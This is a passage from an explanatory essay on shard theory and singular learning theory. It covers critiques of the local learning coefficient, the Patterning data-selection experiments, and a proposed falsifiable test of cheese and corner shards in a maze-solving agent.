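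The theory also requires degeneracy to be exact. Consider a loss of w⁴ + 0.001·w² (the example is not Vaintrob's). Very close to zero, the second term is larger, so the true LLC is 1/2. Once the loss exceeds about 0.000002, the first term is larger and the volume of good settings behaves as if the LLC were 1/4. With n examples, a learner can distinguish losses that differ by about 1/n, so it would need around half a million examples before the true LLC became relevant. Vaintrob thinks that real networks are full of such small imperfections. Their true limit would then be that of an ordinary regular model, apart from minor corrections for symmetries, and this limit tells us little about how they behave with realistic amounts of data.

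He gives two examples where he thinks SLT fails. One is a network learning clock arithmetic. A method from physics called mean field theory predicts that each neuron's weights are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and that the output is approximately right because the errors average out. Experiments agree with this. The leading term in the free energy then comes from the freedom of all those neurons rather than from any single degenerate solution. The term isn't a rational number, whereas an LLC always is.

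The other example is splitting a weight matrix into a product of two smaller ones. SLT makes an interesting prediction if some of the matrix's singular values (which measure how strongly it acts in different directions) are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. But in real weight matrices, most singular values fall off gradually, roughly as 1/i^α for the i-th largest, with α between 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.5, the hundredth is 0.1 and the next is 0.0995, so there is no natural cutoff between large and small values. More directions become relevant as the amount of data grows, whereas an LLC is a fixed number.

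The measurements on Pythia-1B support this point. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* reports that the curvatures around a component have no gap between large and small, so the count of constrained directions keeps growing as the setting that plays the role of sample size increases. When that setting increased a hundredfold, the count grew about sixteenfold, whereas a well-defined LLC would have levelled off. The paper also reports that the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the sampler's estimates were not really local.

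Murfet, answering a similar criticism from someone else, agreed that SLT is not yet a theory of deep learning. He said the accuracy of the large-sample formulas is an empirical question, and that they had worked surprisingly well in the toy network of Chen and colleagues. But that network has fewer than twenty parameters, and Vaintrob's main worry is about high dimensions. Researchers have continued to apply SLT to grokking. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives exact LLCs for a family of shallow networks and uses them to compare solutions that memorise with solutions that generalise. The exact values support definite claims about grokking in those networks, but they don't show whether the LLC controls learning at realistic sample sizes.

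Vaintrob is enthusiastic about much of the experimental work, including the paper on susceptibilities, but thinks it belongs more to statistical physics than to SLT proper. His view affects the two main proposals about shards differently. One uses the critical number of trajectories at which one phase overtakes another. This number comes from the free energy formula, so it is only as accurate as that formula. The other uses susceptibilities, which are covariances over a posterior. Their defining equation holds for any amount of data, so this proposal could still work even if Vaintrob is right, though it would have less to do with SLT. He also hopes that singularities may matter in some smaller set of variables other than the weights. The strengths of shards would be one candidate, though he does not suggest it.

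### Two craters

Gradient descent moves through parameter space in small steps, which makes some solutions much easier to reach than others. In *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, Kaarel Hänni imagines a loss landscape with two craters. The craters look exactly alike at their deepest points, but a valley leads down into only one of them. Gradient descent will find that crater far more often. The LLC is the same at both deepest points, so it cannot explain the difference.

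As a rough illustration of how large the effect could be, suppose a structure needs ten weights, each in the right tenth of its range. If the structure is useful only when all ten are right, a random start has a one in ten billion chance of getting them right. If the first five are useful on their own, the task splits into two searches, each with a one in 100,000 chance. Hänni suspects that in practice structures in networks nearly always form in very small steps, each of which reduces the loss.

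This resembles Udell's story about the lollipop. Reaching for red disks brings reward before the child has learned to cry for them, so the child can learn in steps that each bring reward. A chain of subshards that brought no reward until the end might never form, even if the finished chain were simple.

Simon Pepin Lehalleur, who works on SLT, found most of this compatible with his programme. He said that nobody has claimed, at least for a long time, that SGD behaves like Watanabe's Bayesian learner outside toy models. Hänni had also suggested that many structures form in parallel, each with an "effective loss" that depends on the others. Pepin Lehalleur replied that SLT researchers hope to study the geometry of those losses too, with the LLC as the most important measure but not the only one.

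He also read Hänni as saying that the weights depend heavily on the path while the network's function depends on it very little. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this varies with the inputs, since their networks agreed almost perfectly on familiar strings and disagreed on unfamiliar ones. Shard theorists care most about unfamiliar inputs, because that is where a desire for cheese and a desire for the corner lead to different places.

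Some recent mathematics brings SLT closer to local search. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies a learner that has already reached zero loss but keeps moving because of random noise. Take a loss of x⁴·y², which is zero along both axes. The LLC is 1/2 on the x-axis away from the origin and 1/4 on the y-axis. A learner that starts on the x-axis is pulled towards the origin, more strongly as it gets closer. Once there, it moves onto the y-axis and stays on it. Larsson's results suggest that such a learner generally passes through more and more degenerate regions and ends in the most degenerate one it can reach from its starting point without leaving zero loss.

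Larsson's work is a good reason to doubt Hänni's claim that nothing interesting ever happens during a random walk on a surface of minimal loss. It also shows that path dependence and a bias towards simplicity are compatible. The learner moves towards simpler solutions, but its starting point limits which ones it can reach.

The result does not yet cover real training. Larsson has not proved that the process converges to the limit he describes. He assumes noise of equal strength in every direction and a smooth kind of loss that excludes ReLU networks. His analysis also begins once the loss has reached its minimum, but most shards would presumably form while the agent is still getting better at earning reward.

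### Definitions and facts

Whether a shard must have been built by reinforcement is a matter of definition, so measuring a finished network can't settle it. One could keep Pope and Turner's condition that it must, and store a training record alongside the measurements, or drop the condition and treat the role of reinforcement as a prediction. The choice may matter less than it seems, because two training runs will almost never end at exactly the same weights. If their histories made the agents different, the weights should differ too.

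The conflict between coexisting shards and successive phases is also partly about definitions, and applying the idea of a phase to components removes much of it. Three questions are empirical: whether the components researchers choose correspond to separate values, how much path dependence there is in reinforcement learning, and how accurate the free energy formula is in large networks. On the last question, the evidence from Pythia-1B favours Vaintrob's position, so phase transitions are a weaker basis than susceptibilities for defining shards.

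## Whether a joint theory could be proved wrong

If everyone defined shards through susceptibilities, shard theory would be about something measurable, but the definition alone would not predict anything. The definition picks out the components that respond strongly and in the same direction to a family of contexts, after subtracting the components' shared response. If the shared response is the average, the remaining responses add up to zero, so some are positive and some are negative unless all the components respond identically. A threshold based on their spread doesn't help, because in any list of unequal numbers at least one lies a standard deviation or more from the average. Almost any family of contexts will therefore have a shard, even a family chosen by tossing a coin for each context.

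Picking the family after seeing the results makes this worse. Gordon and colleagues found 510 clusters of responses in a small language model. If someone tested each cluster for an effect on behaviour, with a 5% false-alarm rate, about 25 would pass even if none had any effect. They could probably easily tell a story about past training for each of those 25.

A joint theory can be proved wrong only if researchers fix the contexts, components and threshold in advance. They then have to predict something the definition does not guarantee, such as how behaviour changes when they edit the components.

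### Forecasts from an informal theory

Turner's maze team took some of these precautions. Before the results came out, Turner (as TurnTrout) wrote in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* that each team member had recorded predictions to guard against hindsight bias. He invited readers to do the same.

One critic still thought the theory was too vague to test. The critic had read nothing that ruled out shards being subagents, each with its own utility function and active in certain contexts. Turner replied that only the hypothesis was informal, and that anyone could grade the predictions. For example, he had predicted that the network would tend to go to the top-right 5×5 region and look for cheese once there, because training had reinforced cheese-seeking most strongly in that region.

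Turner is right that the forecast can be graded, but a correct one is evidence for Turner's judgement as much as for shard theory, since someone else could start from the same theory and forecast something different. Peli, a member of the team, later reanalysed four properties of the mazes that had seemed to predict the network's choice. The evidence was strong for two and weak for a third, and the fourth's apparent link to the choice was a statistical artifact.

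### What Pope predicts

In a 2023 AXRP interview, Daniel Filan asked Pope whether shard theory makes falsifiable predictions. Pope said this was difficult for human values because people differ so much. As an example, he said the theory would be unable to explain a general fear of tall sunflowers. People have no inborn reward circuitry for sunflowers, so a shared history of reinforcement could not produce such a fear, and people do not have it. Pope called this a retrodiction, and said the same of most of the theory's successes.

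He does not expect useful AI systems to pursue the same goal in every context. Systems that do may be possible, but he thinks they would be useless, like a language model that someone had trained too hard to sound positive. It steered every conversation towards a wedding party, and when it couldn't, it ended the document and started a new one about a wedding party. The weak point of this prediction is the word "useful". A chess program that only tries to win is useful, so the prediction must be about general systems, and someone would have to say beforehand how general a system has to be.

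Pope also expects that advanced AI will keep learning by predicting data and from reward. He thinks most alternatives will either fail or turn out to be equivalent to these methods. Without a test for when two methods are equivalent, even a successful new method could hardly count as evidence against his prediction.

Pope's use of SLT has a similar problem. He argued that the data largely determine what a network or a brain tends to learn. Filan pointed out that people and language models learn from very different data, so they should end up quite different. Pope partly agreed, but answered that blind and sighted people have much the same values despite their different experience. If different data can lead to either different or similar values, the argument needs a way to tell which differences in the data matter.

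Shard theorists disagree about how much the order of training matters. Critics and supporters often present path dependence as central to the theory, but Pope wrote in a note added to the transcript that deep learning is not very dependent on order. He cited an experiment in which different image classifiers learned the same images in a similar order. An experiment that reversed the order of training could therefore contradict some shard theorists and support others.

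### Choosing data to build a structure

SLT has come closer to a real test. In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet used susceptibilities to decide how to change a model's training data. They then retrained the model and checked whether its internal structure had changed as predicted. Let μ be a list of measurements, one for each component, and h a list of the weights on different kinds of data. For small changes,

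dμ = χ · dh

where χ is a table of susceptibilities with a row for each component and a column for each kind of data. Normally one would use the table to work out what a change in the data does to the structure. Patterning starts from the wanted change in structure and solves for the data.

Suppose that head A has a response of 2 to repeated sequences and 1 to lists, while head B has responses of 1 and 2. To raise A by 3 and leave B alone, we need 2x + y = 3 and x + 2y = 0, which gives x = 2 and y = −1. The training data should contain more repeated sequences and fewer lists. Real tables usually have far more columns than rows, so many different changes would work on paper. Wang and Murfet's formula picks the smallest:

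dh = χ⁺ · dμ

Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the table, a standard substitute for an inverse when the table is not square.

One of their targets was the induction circuit in the language model with three million parameters. They scored each training token by the response pattern that separates this circuit from the other heads. They then weighted the tokens with strong induction scores by 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the loss and trained four models at each weight.

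At a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed, and responses to repeated sequences were about a tenth of their normal size. At weights of 2 and 4, the circuit formed earlier and its heads became better at finding earlier occurrences. Normally trained models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with a weight of 4 often had three.

Suppressing the circuit also changed the responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. Amplifying it worsened performance on the original text, where the normally trained model had the lowest loss of those Wang and Murfet compared.

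A sceptic could have predicted much of this without SLT. If the loss ignores repeated sequences, training does little to teach a model to continue them. A fairer comparison would include models for which a simple text search picked the tokens, but none of the four settings included such models. The search would also take little computation, whereas measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much as training the model.

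In two further experiments, Wang and Murfet changed the data by hand. In the first, they replaced runs of spaces with single spaces. The spacing fin, the group of spaces and line breaks in the plot of responses, lost its shape, and the model's loss on the original text became slightly worse. In the second, they turned half of the closing curly brackets into runs of up to 50. A new fin of brackets appeared, sorted by how many brackets came before each one, and the loss on the original text barely changed. Responses to numbers also changed in both experiments. These results show that the measurements detect real changes in what a model has learned, but they do not test whether susceptibilities are a good way to choose the changes.

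### Counting or nesting

The more impressive experiment used the bracket-judging networks of Li and colleagues, which learn either to count brackets or to check their nesting. Both rules classify every training string correctly, so, according to the free energy formula, the posterior should favour the rule with the lower LLC. Raising the LLC of one rule should push training towards the other.

Wang and Murfet measured how 1,024 training strings affected the LLC in three networks that checked nesting and three that counted. The strings that most raised the LLC of the nesting networks, compared with the counting ones, were "almost nested", meaning they would have been valid without two extra closing brackets at the end. The strings at the other extreme were "almost equal". Their numbers of opening and closing brackets differed by two, and closing brackets usually outnumbered opening ones along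 the way. Wang and Murfet generated thousands of new strings of each kind and used them to replace ordinary invalid strings in the training data. All the new strings are invalid under both rules, so their labels do not favour either rule.

They then trained 100 networks on each version of the data and tested them on strings with matching totals but wrong nesting. A network that checks nesting gets nearly all of these right, and a network that counts gets nearly all of them wrong.

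| Training data | Predicted effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 31.0% |
| More almost-nested strings | Rises for nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.4% |
| More almost-equal strings | Rises for counting | Fell for both, much more for nesting | 49.7% |

With the almost-nested strings, all 100 networks learned to count. Predicting this was risky, because someone without the measurements could easily have guessed that near misses would teach a network to check the nesting more carefully.

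With the almost-equal strings, behaviour changed in the predicted direction but the LLC did not, so whether the prediction succeeded depends on which of the two we grade. Wang and Murfet had meant to make counting more complex but instead made nesting simpler. They suggest the change in the data may have been too large for an equation that holds only for small changes. One could check this by adding a tenth as many strings, then a hundredth. If the LLC for counting still fell, the size of the change would not be the explanation.

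So susceptibilities can predict which structures a change in the data will favour, at least in small models. None of this involved reward, and a rule for judging brackets is not a value. But the bracket task resembles the maze in that two rules agree in training and give different results elsewhere, as going to the cheese and going to the corner did. Wang and Murfet hope to use patterning in such cases in future, for example to make a policy of going to the corner or gathering power more complex, and so less likely to form.

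### Turner's claims as predictions

The table gives one way to turn Turner's three claims about shards into predictions that could fail. Turner did not put them in this form.

| Claim | What to measure | Result that would refute it | Simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent has several goals, each active in certain contexts | How well a model with context-dependent goals predicts choices in new mazes | A model with one fixed objective does at least as well with no more adjustable numbers | The agent values cheese and corner everywhere, minus the cost of the walk |
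| Past reinforcement predicts which goals form and which are active | The accuracy of forecasts made from an agent's reward record before anyone tests it | Forecasts without the record are just as accurate | All agents of this design have similar preferences, whatever their training |
| Each goal consists of parts that one can change separately | How editing each part affects two different steps in pursuing the goal | Edits always weaken both steps together, or random edits separate them equally well | The parts are copies of one another, or the edits do general damage |

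To test the claim about several goals, researchers could use a fairly specific hypothesis from *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, that cheese affects the maze network's decisions only within a certain area around the cheese. They could forecast the size of this area for a new network and compare that forecast with the prediction of a fixed objective, under which the pull of the cheese should depend on the number of steps to reach it. The two predictions would differ if a wall stood between the mouse and nearby cheese.

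Readers of the maze study made conflicting predictions. One expected that as agents improved, describing them as cheese-finders would become simpler and more accurate than describing them with shards, and that this would happen at or below human-level ability. The same reader thought a slight change to the training might be enough to produce a pure cheese-finder, while a defender of shard theory predicted that many slight changes would not produce one. Fitting both descriptions to a series of increasingly capable agents would show who was right.

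Brown and Young have done the most relevant work on the claim about reinforcement. Even when they fitted their model only to agents trained without a second, unrewarded object in the maze, it also predicted the behaviour of agents trained with one. But they did not compare it with a model that gives every agent the same average preferences. That model would be the most direct rival to Turner's claim, because their agents' choices generally depended more on shape than colour.

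Their model also provides a measure of how similar two goals are, which Pope and Turner's definition lacks, and researchers could fix it in advance. For an agent that starts with no preferences, training on a goal with features φ gives another object, with features φ′, the value

v′ = (1/τ) · (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²

If S has no effect, training on a red cross gives a red ring half the cross's value, because the ring shares one of the cross's two features.

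The claim about parts needs two edits with opposite effects. If one edit stops the mouse from turning towards the cheese but leaves it able to follow a path, that might only mean that turning is easier to disrupt. A second edit that stops the mouse from following a path but leaves it able to turn towards the cheese would be much better evidence that the parts are separate.

### A worked test in the open grid

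The following experiment is a hypothetical example that nobody has run. It would test whether susceptibilities can locate a cheese shard separate from a corner shard, using the grid in which a mouse looks for cheese that is sometimes in the top-left corner and sometimes anywhere.

**Agents.** The researchers train 40 agents with the cheese placed at random in 60% of levels and a discount factor of 0.98. They study each agent in the middle phase, which seems to combine cheese-seeking with corner-seeking. To avoid picking convenient moments, they use the automatic rule of Elliott and colleagues, which assigns a network to a phase if the distance between its policy and that phase's ideal policies is at most 15% of the maximum. They use half of the agents to settle the methods and thresholds, and the other half for the test.

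**Scores.** The grid is small enough for the researchers to calculate the mouse's choices in every state. The cheese score covers the 100 squares outside the top row and left column. For each square, it averages the probability of going up when the cheese is straight above with the probability of going left when the cheese is straight to the left. The corner score covers states in which the mouse is on the top or left edge and the cheese is below and to the right. It is the average probability of moving along the edge towards the corner. These are the scores for ideal versions of the policies that Elliott and colleagues describe:

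| Policy | Cheese score | Corner score |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Goes up or left with equal probability (first phase) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Goes to the corner and ignores the cheese | 0.5 | 1 |
| Goes to the corner, through the cheese if possible (middle phase) | 1 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese (last phase) | 1 | 0 |

An edit that removes only cheese-seeking should therefore lower an agent's first score from 1 to 0.5 and leave its second at 1. General damage would lower both scores.

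**Measurement.** The components are single channels of the convolutional layers, because whole blocks of layers would probably contain machinery for both habits. Increasing the share of levels with randomly placed cheese changes the regret in proportion to the difference between the two kinds of level. The susceptibility of a channel C is therefore

χ = −Cov(φ_C, G_random − G_corner)

where G_random is the regret with randomly placed cheese and G_corner is the regret with cheese in the corner. A strongly negative value means that the disturbances to the channel that hurt the agent tend to hurt it more when the cheese is elsewhere. These are the candidates for a cheese shard, and the channels with strongly positive values are the candidates for a corner shard. Since the middle policy is not optimal, the sampler might slide towards a better one, so the researchers discard any sampling run in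 which regret falls clearly below its starting value.

Before editing anything, the researchers list the 5% of channels with the most negative values and the 5% with the most positive. An edit replaces a channel's output with its average over all states. Editing the negative group should bring the cheese score down to 0.75 or less and leave the corner score at 0.9 or more. Editing the positive group should do the same with the two scores swapped. The prediction fails unless both happen in at least 15 of the 20 test agents.

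The prediction could easily fail, because Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between a head's susceptibility and the effect of removing it. So the test is not circular, though it may look so because the susceptibilities already depend on performance in the same kinds of level. The researchers also edit random groups of channels of the same size, and the channels whose activity changes most when the cheese moves. If editing the channels that respond to the cheese separates the habits equally well, susceptibilities are unnecessary for finding the shard.

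The edits test where cheese-seeking is in the network but not whether reinforcement built it. To test the second, the researchers find the starting states to which the cheese channels respond most negatively. They train 100 new agents without the top 5% of these states, keeping the share of levels with randomly placed cheese at 60%. They train another 100 without the same number of other states, matched for the distance between mouse and cheese, and 100 more normally. At a time fixed in advance, when most normal agents have reached the middle phase, more agents in the first group than in the other two should be going to the corner and ignoring the cheese.

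A hundred agents per group should be enough to detect a large effect. When Elliott and colleagues removed two small sets of starting states in their later study, the gap between the affected agents and the comparison group was 22 percentage points. That gap is about four standard errors with 100 agents in each group, but only about two with 25.

### What a failed prediction would refute

If the edits did not separate the habits, shard theory could be wrong about this agent, the susceptibilities could be inaccurate, or the components identified from them might not be the shards. Two further checks would help distinguish these explanations.

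One test is to increase the share of levels with randomly placed cheese from 60% to 61% and sample again around the same weights. If the susceptibilities are accurate, they should predict how the measurements on each channel change, but this prediction doesn't depend on shards. The other test is to search directly for a group of channels, no larger than the original groups, whose removal weakens cheese-seeking but not corner-seeking.

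Suppose the susceptibilities pass their check. If the search finds a group that they did not reveal, the two habits are separate and the link between shards and susceptibilities is wrong. If the search finds nothing, that is evidence against shard theory, at least for this agent, because the habits seem to share their machinery. If the susceptibilities fail their check, the experiment provides little evidence about the link, but the search can still show whether the habits are separate.

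A defender could object that shards lie along directions that span several channels. That may be true, and researchers could repeat the test with components learned from the weights. But the defender would have to name those components before the next test, or the same objection could excuse any number of failures. The defender would also have to say in advance whether the grid is too simple for shards. If a failure there would not count against shard theory, a success should not count for much in its favor.

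Experiments could refute the assumption that SLT's theorems describe networks trained by SGD, though not the theorems themselves. *Patterning* treats this assumption as a hypothesis that its results support. If the free energy formula turned out to be useless for predicting training, shard theorists would have little reason to use the theorems.

Shard theory's claim about reinforcement is also flexible. On AXRP, Pope described an experiment in which experimenters sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. When the experimenters then injected the rats with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the sprayer. They had only had unpleasant experiences with it, so a simple reading of past reinforcement gives the wrong prediction. Pope explained that the genome sets up a predictor for salt in the mouth, and a rule that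 makes whatever triggers the predictor attractive when the body lacks salt. This is plausible for rats, but each such addition makes the claim harder to refute. The grid agent has no genome and its whole reward function is known, so there is much less room for such additions.

The test could also partly succeed. The edits might separate the two habits, while removing the selected starting states might make no more difference than removing others. That would support Turner's claim about several goals, because the agent would have separate contextual parts, but it would count against this way of identifying the reinforcement events that built those parts.
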